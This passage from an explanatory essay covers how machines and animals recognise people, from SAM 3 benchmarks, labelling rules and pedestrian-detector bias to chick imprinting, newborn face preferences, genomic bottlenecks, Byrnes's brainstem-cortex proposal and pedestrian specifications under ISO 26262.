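All these detectors look for a category that somebody chose before training. In 2021 the AI company OpenAI published CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the lists similar when the picture and text belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To recognise a dog, a program compares the picture's list with the list for "a photo of a dog". CLIP sorted 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

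CLIP classifies whole pictures, so researchers had to add a way to locate things within them. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) traces the development from GLIP and Grounding DINO, which match a phrase to a region of the picture, to Meta's SAM 3. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes a faster alternative, YOLO-World, which works in real time but is somewhat less accurate. With these systems, the delivery robot's programmer can type "person in a wheelchair" instead of collecting pictures and training a detector. However, SAM 3 needs a separate search for each phrase, so a long list of phrases slows the robot down.

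SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) marks the pixels of every object that matches a short phrase. Its categories come from phrases that a program proposed for pictures. A model marked the objects matching each phrase, and annotators accepted or rejected the marks, checked that no objects were missing and corrected mistakes. After collecting 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases this way, the team trained other models on the annotators' decisions and used them for much of the checking, which roughly doubled the pace. The high-quality training set eventually had 4 million different phrases.

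For SAM 3, thousands of small decisions took the place of a definition of a person. Annotators could reject a phrase as too vague, and someone had to decide whether "mirror" includes the frame. For the main test, three annotators marked each picture independently, and the scoring allowed for more than one reasonable interpretation.

The score is the product of two numbers. One measures how well the marked pixels match when the object is present, up to 100. The other measures how well the system detects whether the object is present, from −1 to 1, where guessing scores 0. SAM 3 scored 65.9 and 0.82, which gives about 54. The estimated human score was 72.8, and the best earlier system Carion and colleagues tested reached 24.6. These scores cover phrases of every kind, so SAM 3 may do better or worse on people. A successor, Meta's *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for tracking several objects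 together.

Two experiments by Carion and colleagues bear on the dispute between Sutton and Brooks. In one, they added a component that decides whether the object appears anywhere in the picture, leaving the rest of the network to locate it. This raised the score from 50.7 to 52.2. In the other, they added 30 training phrases per picture for things that were plausible but absent, which raised the score from 28.3 to 43.0. The gain from more examples was about ten times as large as the gain from a cleverer design, as Sutton would expect. But the second experiment also fits Brooks's argument, because people made the original judgements about what was absent, and the models that proposed and checked further phrases learned partly from those judgements.

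### What the labelling guide decides

Annotators draw boxes according to a labelling guide, which specifies what counts as a person. Zhang and colleagues wrote one in 2016 when they relabelled the Caltech video. In 2017, some of the same researchers published CityPersons, a set of mostly German street pictures labelled under different rules.

| | Caltech, relabelled | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | counts as a person | separate category, "rider" |
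| Someone sitting on a bench | no separate category | separate category, "sitting person" |
| Reflection in a window | no explicit rule, probably ignored | ignored |
| Poster of a person | ignored | ignored |
| Dense crowd | ignored | ignored as a group |

"Ignored" means that a detection there does not count as a false alarm and the lack of one does not count as a miss. A detector's score therefore does not fall if it reports every poster as a person or fails to detect a crowd. The usual CityPersons test also ignores riders and seated people, and scores only pedestrians who are standing, walking or running. If annotators classed a wheelchair user as sitting, a detector could miss her every time and still get a perfect score. The hand-written program missed the wheelchair user because of a rule about legs, and a labelling rule could have the same result here.

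These choices may be sensible for the purpose. A cyclist moves faster than a pedestrian, so a car's planning software may need to treat the two differently. The danger is that someone reuses a detector for another purpose without reading the guide.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely a detector's boxes match the labels used to train it. The original Caltech annotators marked people in some frames, and software filled in the frames between by moving the boxes in straight lines. People bob up and down as they walk, so many of the boxes were slightly too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues trained one type of detector on the original labels and again on their corrected labels, then measured how much its boxes overlapped with each set, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

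| Labels used for training | Overlap with original labels | Overlap with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Corrected | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Each version agreed better with the labels it was trained on, so the detector had learned the annotators' errors along with their knowledge. Labels also affect test results. The same 2018 detector had a miss rate of 6.45% on the original labels and 4.36% on the corrected ones.

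### Texture, shape and surroundings as proxy cues

Labels mark which boxes contain people, but they don't specify which features of the picture to use. Training will pick up any feature that reduces the error, including a proxy cue.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a widely used network trained on ImageNet. When the researchers trained the same network on pictures that a program had repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its figure rose to 81%. Much of the preference for texture had therefore come from the training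 pictures.

Newer systems also rely on proxy cues, though not always the same ones. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs edited with an image generator. The edits gave an object a misleading pattern (giraffe markings on a suitcase), put it in misleading surroundings (a teddy bear in snow) or changed its apparent material (a dove turned into crystal). People checked 48,423 edits and kept 2,146. The researchers then gave each model a false phrase, such as "giraffe", "polar bear" or "living dove", and counted how often it accepted it.

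| | Pattern changed | Surroundings changed | Material changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| SAM 3, checked by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

SAM 3 was usually correct despite misleading patterns, which suggests that it relies less heavily on texture than the networks of 2018 did. Misleading shapes caused errors far more often. The tests are not directly comparable, because the networks of 2018 had to assign a category to every picture, whereas SAM 3 could reject a phrase. The wording may also explain part of the result in the last column, since a crystal dove still has the shape that people call a dove, and SAM 3 may give too little weight to "living".

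Adding GPT-5.5, a general language model that also processes images, more than halved the errors about material but increased those about surroundings. Overall, the share of false phrases accepted fell from 21.2% to 13.5%.

The last kind of error would make the delivery robot stop for a statue, much like stopping for the mannequin in the shop doorway, which wastes time but harms nobody. Relying on surroundings is more dangerous if it also makes a detector overlook a person in an unusual place, such as someone lying in the road. Liang and colleagues tested false phrases on one edited object per picture, so their false-alarm figures don't measure how often that happens.

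### Children and skin tone

A detector with a low average miss rate can still miss people in some groups much more often. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 top-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with eight neural-network detectors on four sets of street pictures, including only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults.

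Faster R-CNN, a general detector trained to find many kinds of object, missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. The four detectors built specially for pedestrians each missed at least 46% of children. Li and colleagues did not count false alarms, so some of the general detectors may have missed fewer people because they reported people more readily. This would not explain why all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults.

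Part of the reason may be that children take up fewer pixels. They are also scarce in these pictures, with 591 labelled children and 19,524 adults. According to the 2019 study, children are often at school during working hours, when a camera car might be filming, and they run, play and bend down more than adults. More pictures of children would help with scarcity and unusual postures but would not make each child larger in the picture. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the picture would help separate these causes.

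Darkness raised the average miss rate for adults from 18.80% by day to 37.72% at night, and for children from 41.25% to 63.20%. The night figure for children comes from only about 70 of them, so it is much less certain than the figure for adults.

The evidence on skin tone conflicts. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the average miss rates for light-skinned people (30.15%) and dark-skinned people (29.71%). Three of the general detectors did show a significant difference, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites two studies with the opposite result. One, by Benjamin Wilson and colleagues in 2019, used pictures from the same American collection. The other, which appears to be an earlier version of Li and colleagues' article, reported a miss rate about 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people.

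A result that can reverse between versions of one study probably depends on details of the detectors, the labels or the scoring. Li and colleagues could use the skin tone of only 789 dark-skinned people, all from one collection. The higher miss rate for children is much better established, since it was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture set. A robot's makers would have to test their own detector for differences by skin tone, at the times of day when they intend to use it.

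### When misses repeat

Most of these figures count each appearance of a person in a picture separately, but a robot sees the same person in many frames. Suppose that the delivery robot's detector misses 5% of people per frame and that the robot has ten frames in which to notice someone. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing that person in all ten is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. The robot's makers could reasonably ignore it.

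Now suppose the detector always misses the 5% of people who wear a certain coat and always finds everyone else. The miss rate per frame is still 5%, but the chance of missing a randomly chosen person in all ten frames is also 5%, and more frames would not reduce it. If instead 1% of people wear the coat and the detector misses everyone else about 4% of the time, independently in each frame, the miss rate per frame is again 5%. The chance of missing a person in all ten frames is then almost exactly 1%.

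The rate per frame alone cannot distinguish these three detectors, so the makers have to follow each person through the video and count how many people each detector never finds. *Occlusion for Free* similarly resamples people instead of pictures to calculate its margins of error, because its 269 detections of heavily hidden pedestrians came from only 107 people.

Real misses probably lie between the extremes. Some will be short-lived, because a walker's legs separate and come together within a second, and a passing van hides someone only briefly. Others may last for all ten frames, because a child remains small and a person waiting at a crossing may stand still.

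Clothing can have this effect too. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues cite research in which detectors that combine visible and thermal pictures had come to depend too much on the thermal one. They struggled to detect people who were clear in the visible picture but hidden from the thermal camera, for example by a heat-insulating jacket. A second sensor therefore protects a person only if it works when the first fails and the recogniser uses it. Two detectors that each miss 5% of people will both miss the same person only 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent, but still 5% of the time if the same coats defeat both.

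## How an animal comes to recognise its own kind

Pedestrian detectors learn from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people, but babies get no such labels. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, mentions a program for answering questions about pictures that needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who heard one label every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to hear that many, and most of what a child sees comes with no label. Other animals have even less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch.

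Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, concludes that most animal behaviour is inborn. In one of his examples, closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. An animal might also be born able to recognise its own kind. Its genes would then have to contain some information about what its kind looks like, and it is not obvious that they have room for it.

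### How much a genome can hold

The human genome is a chain of about 3 billion chemical units of four types. Two bits are enough to record which of the four a unit is, so the whole chain can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador compared the genome's capacity with the length of a complete list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. To record where one connection leads, the list has to pick one cell out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. The full list needs

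10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, could not store it.

So human genes do not list the brain's connections one by one, though the genes of a small enough animal could. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells. A table of which cells connect to which would need 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds up to 200 million bits.

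Despite the gap, lack of space in the genome cannot by itself rule out an inborn face recogniser. Viola and Jones's face detector uses 6,061 features, each chosen from about 180,000 possible ones. Each choice takes 18 bits to specify. If each feature's threshold and vote take another 32 bits, the whole detector needs about 300,000 bits, or 0.005% of the genome's capacity. At 32 bits each, the 60 million weights of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition would fill about a third of the genome. However, most of the genome is not available for this, and a growing brain does not copy its connections from a table.

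Genes can also get around the limit by fixing rules for wiring instead of single connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, though not one that does anything interesting. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules can build a circuit that does a particular job. They used a large neural network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to sort handwritten digits, and a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. The small network received the labels of two cells in the large network and calculated how strongly they should connect. Repeating this for every pair produced a complete large network. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections more closely, rebuilt the large network from it, and repeated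 the cycle 500 times.

Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network to set the weights of a large one that sorts digits. The small network had 1,973 adjustable numbers, 322 times fewer than the large one. Before any further training, the large network sorted 94% of digits correctly, compared with 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. When the small network had only 613 adjustable numbers, the large one still sorted 79% correctly. Shuffling the large network's weights reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, so the small network had encoded a specific arrangement of weights.

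This is good evidence that compact rules can build a specific recogniser, but weaker evidence about how brains do it. The networks were compressed far less than the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need, though one that played a video game still worked well at about 3,500-fold. Each cycle also put what the large network had learned back into the "genome", whereas an animal's learning doesn't rewrite its genes in this way. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic, but think the net effect is similar to natural selection. The rules were also narrow, since a network built for digits learned to sort pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

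### What chicks follow

A newly hatched chick approaches conspicuous moving things, usually its mother, and soon prefers whatever it has been following to anything else. Biologists call this imprinting. Chicks will imprint on a red box if that is what they see. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him.

In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and others at Cambridge found that two processes shape what a chick prefers. They hatched chicks in the dark, showed some a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed jungle fowl (the wild ancestor of the chicken), and later measured which object the chicks ran towards. Chicks that had seen the box learned to prefer it, but chicks that had seen neither object still developed a preference for the fowl. Damage to one part of the forebrain removed the learned preference for the box and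 had much less effect on chicks trained with the fowl.

The inborn preference is not very selective. In 1988 Johnson and Horn reported that inexperienced chicks preferred an intact stuffed fowl to a jumble of its parts, but were equally attracted to a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat. A head and neck in the right arrangement seemed to be enough. Movement is a similarly rough cue. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that newly hatched chicks preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random, but were just as attracted to dots that moved like a walking cat.

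A chick that approached polecats would soon be killed, but few chicks meet a polecat before they meet their mother. The rough cue brings the chick close to her, and the chick then learns the details that distinguish her from other hens. By the same process, a chick hatched in an incubator can become attached to a person or a box.

The cowbird, a North American bird, grows up in the nests of other species, as the cuckoo does, so imprinting on whoever feeds it would mislead it. Mark Hauber and colleagues reported in 2001 that young cowbirds respond more strongly to the chattering call of adult cowbirds than to the calls of other birds. They hypothesised that the call works as a password, and that the young cowbird then learns what the caller looks like.

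### What newborn babies look at

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 newborn babies with a median age of nine minutes. They slowly moved head-shaped boards across each baby's view and measured how far the baby turned its head and eyes to follow. Babies followed a simple drawn face further than a blank board or a face with its features jumbled. Many researchers doubted the result. In 1991 Johnson, who had previously studied chicks, repeated the experiment with colleagues in two maternity hospitals and again found that babies in their first hour followed the face further. In a third experiment, with older babies, this preference declined during the second month.

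Johnson and the psychologist John Morton explained the findings with a theory much like the one for chicks. As *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes it, a mechanism called Conspec, below the cortex (the brain's outer layer), responds from birth to the arrangement of a face and makes the baby look. A second mechanism, Conlearn, in the cortex, then learns about faces from what the baby has looked at. On their theory, the decline in the second month comes when the cortex begins to take over.

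The main dispute is whether newborns prefer faces themselves or anything top-heavy. A face has two eyes above one mouth, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns would also draw newborns to faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) describes one possible reason for such a preference, which is that the part of the retina that sees the upper half of the view has more receptors and is more sensitive. It also cites an experiment in which newborns preferred patterns with more elements at the top, whether or not the patterns looked like a face. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018), the preference for top-heavy shapes is gone by three months, and only the preference for faces remains.

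Top-heaviness cannot explain everything, though. Newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one, and in each pair both faces are equally top-heavy. Teresa Farroni and colleagues found in 2005 that newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when its features were dark on a pale background, as eyes and mouths usually are, but not when they were pale on dark. Newborns may have quickly learned some of these preferences, since they also prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they cannot have inherited. Tests in the first minutes of life, or on animals that have never seen a face, are therefore more informative than tests on newborns a few days old. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) reports a preference for face-like patterns in inexperienced chicks and tortoises.

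Which side is right may not matter much for explaining how recognition begins. A baby that looks at anything dark, top-heavy and moving will mostly look at faces, because little else near a cot fits that description. Like the red spot in a gull's nest, the cue only has to work in the place where the young animal is.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Babies see faces within minutes of birth, which makes it hard to separate what is inborn from what they learn. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. For the next month he let each monkey see faces of only one of the two species. Soon they could distinguish only the faces of that species, and had marked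 difficulty regaining the ability to distinguish those of the other.

McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) took this, along with studies of genes and newborns, as evidence against the traditional view that face recognition develops mainly through experience. They still gave experience a role, for instance in narrowing the range of faces a baby can tell apart.

A second experiment gave a very different result. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while they raised three rhesus macaques by hand. They played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and fur-covered dummies. The macaques could hear and smell other monkeys in the same room but not see them. Four more macaques grew up normally for comparison.

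The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures. In a normal macaque, several patches of the temporal lobe respond more to faces than to other objects. These patches form over the first five or six months of life. In the three monkeys that had not seen faces, they were weak, inconsistent from scan to scan, or missing. Patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in their usual places. In the region the researchers measured, an average of 311 cubic millimetres responded more to hands than to objects in these three monkeys, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys.

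When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, these three monkeys each looked longer at the hands, while the four normal monkeys each looked significantly longer at the faces. People wearing gloves had fed and played with the three monkeys all their lives. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their surroundings. They think that genes supply only a general map of the visual field, and that the part of the map where a monkey usually sees faces comes to specialise in them.

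Arcaro and colleagues also questioned Sugita's statistics. They reported that although his monkeys raised without seeing faces looked at faces more than at objects on average, neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. Both were significant in his normally raised monkeys. That weakens the case for an inborn preference, but a non-significant result in a small group is poor evidence that no preference exists.

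Arcaro and colleagues' own experiment has a similar weakness, because it did not test what the monkeys looked at before they were 90 days old. If young monkeys develop as human babies do, an inborn preference could have appeared and disappeared by then. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) cites a study of three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without seeing faces, that supports the idea of an early, coarse representation of faces. Arcaro and colleagues accept that an inborn tendency could have been lost through lack of use, but reply that a tendency that needs experience to persist is weak and hard to distinguish from learning.

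The two sides have since moved closer. In a later letter, Livingstone, the senior researcher on the mask experiment, supported Johnson's model, in which structures below the cortex guide a baby's early looking, but rejected the idea of a face template. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the early cue is specific to faces.

Sugita's monkeys may also have been able to tell faces apart without any inborn knowledge of them. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience* (2021) reports that a group of face-selective units developed in a network trained without faces. General learning about objects might therefore provide part of the ability, but it would not explain a preference for looking at faces.

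According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024), the monkeys raised by masked carers never developed face patches of normal strength, even after they began to see faces. Yet all three settled normally into groups of young monkeys, so recognising one's own kind evidently does not depend on faces alone. By then they knew the sounds and smells of other monkeys and had seen their own hands and bodies.

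### Whether genes can point to a learned concept

If a child does learn the concept of a person largely from experience, something still has to connect that concept to the right reactions, such as wanting company or feeling sorry for someone who is hurt. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot make this connection directly, and he explained why by comparing the genome with the designer of an AI system.

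Suppose the designer wants her system to value trees. She can expect it to learn some concept of a tree, but before training she doesn't know which of its millions of numbers will represent trees, or how. So she can't write code in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Turner thought that genes face the same obstacle. A child's concept of a person, or of death, forms after birth, somewhere in a network of brain cells, and nothing in the genome can depend on its exact location. He pointed out that people born blind have brains organised very differently, which probably puts their concept of a person in a different place, yet they care about other people as much as anyone.

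Turner accepted that genes can wire reactions to signals that arrive at a predictable place. The fibres from the eye always enter the brain along the same route, so genes could build a crude face detector there. His argument concerns only what the brain learns later. During the discussion, he gave estimates ranging from 3 to 8% for the chance that evolution had found a way around the obstacle for several interesting mental events.

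One reply is that a few examples can pick out a concept wherever it forms in the brain. Genes might encode something like ten rough pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, some process could find the cells that responded most strongly to all ten and connect the reaction to them. The pictures would only have to distinguish trees from the other concepts the brain had learned, not define a tree. They could also be very small, since ten pictures of 24 by 24 black or white pixels take up 5,760 bits. Turner answered that schemes like this sound plausible but mostly fail when somebody tries them. The reply does show that the problem can be solved in principle, but it does not explain what in a brain would search for the right cells.

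Another reply is that genes may only need to influence attention, without locating a concept such as "snake". People learn to fear snakes and spiders easily. Psychologists once attributed this to an inborn fear, but a more recent explanation is that the visual system tends to notice shapes like theirs. Someone who notices snakes more often has more chances to learn to fear them, even if the fear itself works the same way for snakes as for anything else.

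The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected from behaviour genetics. Studies of twins find that people's values are partly heritable, and Miller argued that this is hard to reconcile with a theory in which values come mostly from experience and a few simple rewards. The reasoning behind such studies is that identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>f</sub> are the correlations between the scores of identical and fraternal twins, a rough estimate of heritability is

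2 × (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>f</sub>).

In 2010, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues reported that scores for remembering faces had a correlation of 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives an estimate of 0.82 for the share of variation due to genes. This must be too high, because that share cannot exceed the identical twins' correlation of 0.70. Still, genes clearly matter a great deal to how well people recognise each other.

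Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is associated with differences in their genes, not how those genes act. For example, a gene that made babies look at eyes slightly longer could make them better at recognising faces as adults, without specifying where the brain will store its concept of a face. Miller's evidence counts against the view that genes hardly affect values. Turner's claim was narrower, and he agreed that genes shape the whole brain indirectly.

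### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out how an inborn reaction could become attached to a learned concept. His first attempt, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), only offered examples of the kind of mechanism to look for. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) gives a more complete answer, though Byrnes still calls it a sketch in the subtitle.

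Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns about the world during life. The other includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and works according to logic that the genes specify. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account, the second system sets the goals and rewards that determine what the first one learns. The difficulty is that the first system's concepts have no labels the second could use. For a child and a spider, the proposal runs roughly like this:

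1. A crude inborn detector responds to something small and dark that scuttles. Byrnes places such detectors in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes.
2. The brainstem starts a fear reaction and turns the child's attention to the spider, whether or not she wants to look.
3. Because she is attending to the spider, the activity in her cortex at that moment mostly represents the spider, including any concept of spiders she has already learned.
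4. A predictor, which Byrnes places in the amygdala, receives this activity and learns to give the same signal as the crude detector.
5. Later the concept alone is enough. The child shudders when somebody tells her there is a spider on her back, although she cannot see it.

For people, the crude detector might respond to face-like patterns, voices or a human way of walking. The learned predictor would then signal whenever the child thought of a person, even one who was not in the room.

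A standard learning rule shows how the takeover could work. Let *s* be 1 when the crude detector fires and 0 when it does not, and let *v* be what the predictor expects when a certain concept is active. After each encounter,

new *v* = *v* + *α*(*s* − *v*),

where *α* sets the speed of learning. If *v* starts at 0, *α* is 0.1 and the detector fires every time, *v* reaches 0.88 after 20 encounters.

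The predictor can become more accurate than the detector that trains it. Suppose the detector fires in 60% of a child's encounters with people, because it misses those who have their backs turned, and in 5% of her encounters with other things. Then *v* will settle around 0.6 for "person" and around 0.05 for other things. If the reaction occurs whenever *v* is above 0.3, the child will also react to people seen from behind. This depends on her having learned a concept that separates people from everything else, and on the false alarms being scattered across different things. A doll with a painted face might set off the detector nearly every time, and the child would then learn to react to dolls too.

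One objection is that the spider is never the only thing around, so if it drops onto an exercise bike, the child should learn to fear exercise bikes too. Byrnes partly accepts this. He thinks the effect is limited because the spider holds most of the child's attention at the crucial moment, and that any slight fear of the bike fades when nothing further happens. Under the same rule, one bad experience would raise *v* for the bike to 0.1, and ten uneventful ones would reduce it to about 0.035.

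But the same fading should affect people. A child often thinks about her mother when her mother is elsewhere and the detector is not firing, and each time *v* for "person" should fall a little. Byrnes therefore adds that the brainstem controls the speed of learning, *α*. If *α* is close to zero when nothing has caught the child's attention, thinking about an absent person barely changes *v*.

The evidence is much better for the beginning of this chain than for the end. Chicks and newborn babies turn towards crude cues. *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) reviews evidence that a pathway through the superior colliculus processes faces, and argues that newborns probably rely on it because their cortex is still immature. Experiments on animals have also established that the amygdala learns to predict threats.

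It is conjecture that a similar predictor learns to recognise people, and that its learning speed is controlled. The assumption that the cortex starts from random connections needs at least some qualification, because Livingstone's group found a map of the visual field in newborn macaques. Faces also cannot be the only cue. Byrnes himself notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so voices or touch would have to train the predictor in their case.

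Byrnes's theory and Arcaro and colleagues' theory make different predictions about an animal's first weeks. If monkeys learn to look at faces only because faces bring food and comfort, a monkey that has never seen a face should not look at one longer than at an equally top-heavy pattern, however young it is. If monkeys have a crude face detector, it should look longer at the face from the start. A wider range of controls, including upside-down and asymmetrical patterns, would help to distinguish the two theories, and *Face detection mechanisms* recommends both kinds of pattern.

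### What the genes specify

The argument from animals assumes that nobody specified how animals should recognise their own kind. This is true if "specify" requires a designer. But the premise also suggests that recognition arose only from selection or experience, and the evidence from chicks contradicts this. Before a chick has seen anything, its genes have fixed part of the mechanism by supplying a rough cue, a tendency to approach whatever fits it, and a way of learning from what the chick then sees. The genes do not define a hen, and the cue alone cannot distinguish a hen from a polecat. The case is similar but less certain for human babies, because their cue may be no more specific than top-heaviness.

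This weakens the conclusion that engineers should leave recognition entirely to selection or learning. A hand-written rule far too crude to serve as a recogniser might still be good enough to train one, as long as its errors do not all fall on the same kind of object and it is used where the rough cue is usually right. For a chick, that place is the nest, where the first thing with a head and neck is almost always its mother.

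## Attempts to specify a pedestrian since 2011

Regulators and courts may expect a carmaker to show that its braking system recognises pedestrians well enough. The usual way to show this starts from written requirements. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars that first appeared in 2011, assumes that engineers can state what each part of a system must do before they build it.

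Engineers who follow the standard first list hazards, such as driving too close to the vehicle in front. They set a safety goal for each hazard and break each goal down into hardware and software requirements. Programmers write code to meet the software requirements, and testers check each stage against the one before. Finally, the company assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A reader should be able to trace any piece of safety-related code back to the hazard it guards against.

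Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, credit Spanfelner and colleagues (2012) with pointing out that it may be impossible to specify perception completely, because it deals in human categories such as "pedestrian". Seshia (2021) raised the same problem for vehicles in the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asking: "How do you specify 'a car'?"

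A neural network trained to find pedestrians has no specification, and people cannot understand its inner workings. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods for verifying and testing software would still apply to a component with only one of these problems, giving more weight to the strongly recommended methods. If the component lacks only a specification, about half of the methods still apply. If it has a specification but people cannot understand its workings, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods, which include reading through the code.

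They think training pictures cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every possible picture, including those nobody has taken, whereas a training set is a finite list. A network gets most of that list right simply because training adjusted the network until it did.

### Partial specifications and the grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki still wanted engineers to write down as much as they could. They proposed partial specifications, which every correct recogniser must satisfy but which do not settle every case. Let *F*(*x*) be the recogniser's answer, yes or no, to whether picture *x* shows a pedestrian. A partial specification can then take several forms:

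- A sufficient condition settles that some things are pedestrians. If *x* meets it, then *F*(*x*) = yes. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing.
- A necessary condition settles that some things are not. If *F*(*x*) = yes, then *x* must meet it. Their example is being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- An invariant is a change *g* to the picture that must leave the answer alone, so that *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*). Examples are moving the person one pixel to the right, or adding snow.
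- An equivariant is a change that must alter the output in a matching way, so that *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*F*(*x*)). If a detector draws boxes around people, shifting the picture should shift the boxes.
- Other constraints concern statistics or context. The heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution, for instance, and a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Engineers can use such statements to choose training pictures, to penalise a network during training, or to check its output on the road. Salay and Czarnecki say that the conditions hold only with high likelihood. A mannequin on the pavement meets the sufficient condition, and a tall man with a child on his shoulders may fail the necessary one.

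A more serious difficulty is that the terms in a specification need recognisers of their own. In logical notation, the sufficient condition is that the picture contains parts *l*, *l*′, *a*, *a*′, *t* and *h* for which Leg(*l*), Leg(*l*′), Arm(*a*), Arm(*a*′), Torso(*t*) and Head(*h*) are all true. A computer that has only pixels cannot check any of these statements without a way to recognise legs, arms, torsos and heads. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, since the specification describes a pedestrian, a concept nobody can fully specify, in terms of four others with the same problem.

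Words such as "height", "distance" and "speed" are easier to ground, because instruments can measure these quantities once a program has separated an object from its background. But these measurements do not distinguish a person from a post of the same height, and the words that do, such as "arm" and "head", need a recogniser.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing the specification as a deformable part model, a type of detector with movable templates that Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed. People can inspect the templates, and a computer can compare them with pixels. However, part of such a model is set by training, so the specification would itself contain a learned recogniser.

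They also suggest avoiding the category "pedestrian" where possible. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but they think engineers could specify the detection of all obstacles within 10 metres and program it using radar or laser sensors. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. This is presence sensing again, and it fails when the car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person. The car would also brake for things a driver would rightly ignore, which is riskier on a road than in a factory because another vehicle may be close behind.

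### Bounds, human performance and descriptions

A simple alternative to a full specification is to limit which pedestrians the detector must find. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives possible limits on height, distance and how much of the person is hidden. Adding a detection rate would give a requirement that the detector find more than 99% of pedestrians who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, between 3 and 50 metres away and less than half hidden. Fraunhofer mentions a rate above 99% as a usual safety expectation and reports that current networks do not meet it.

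Such limits make testing manageable, but they exclude some people who are on the road. Someone lying down may rise less than 50 centimetres above the ground, so a tester who measures height from the road surface would leave them out. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may be more than half hidden until the last second.

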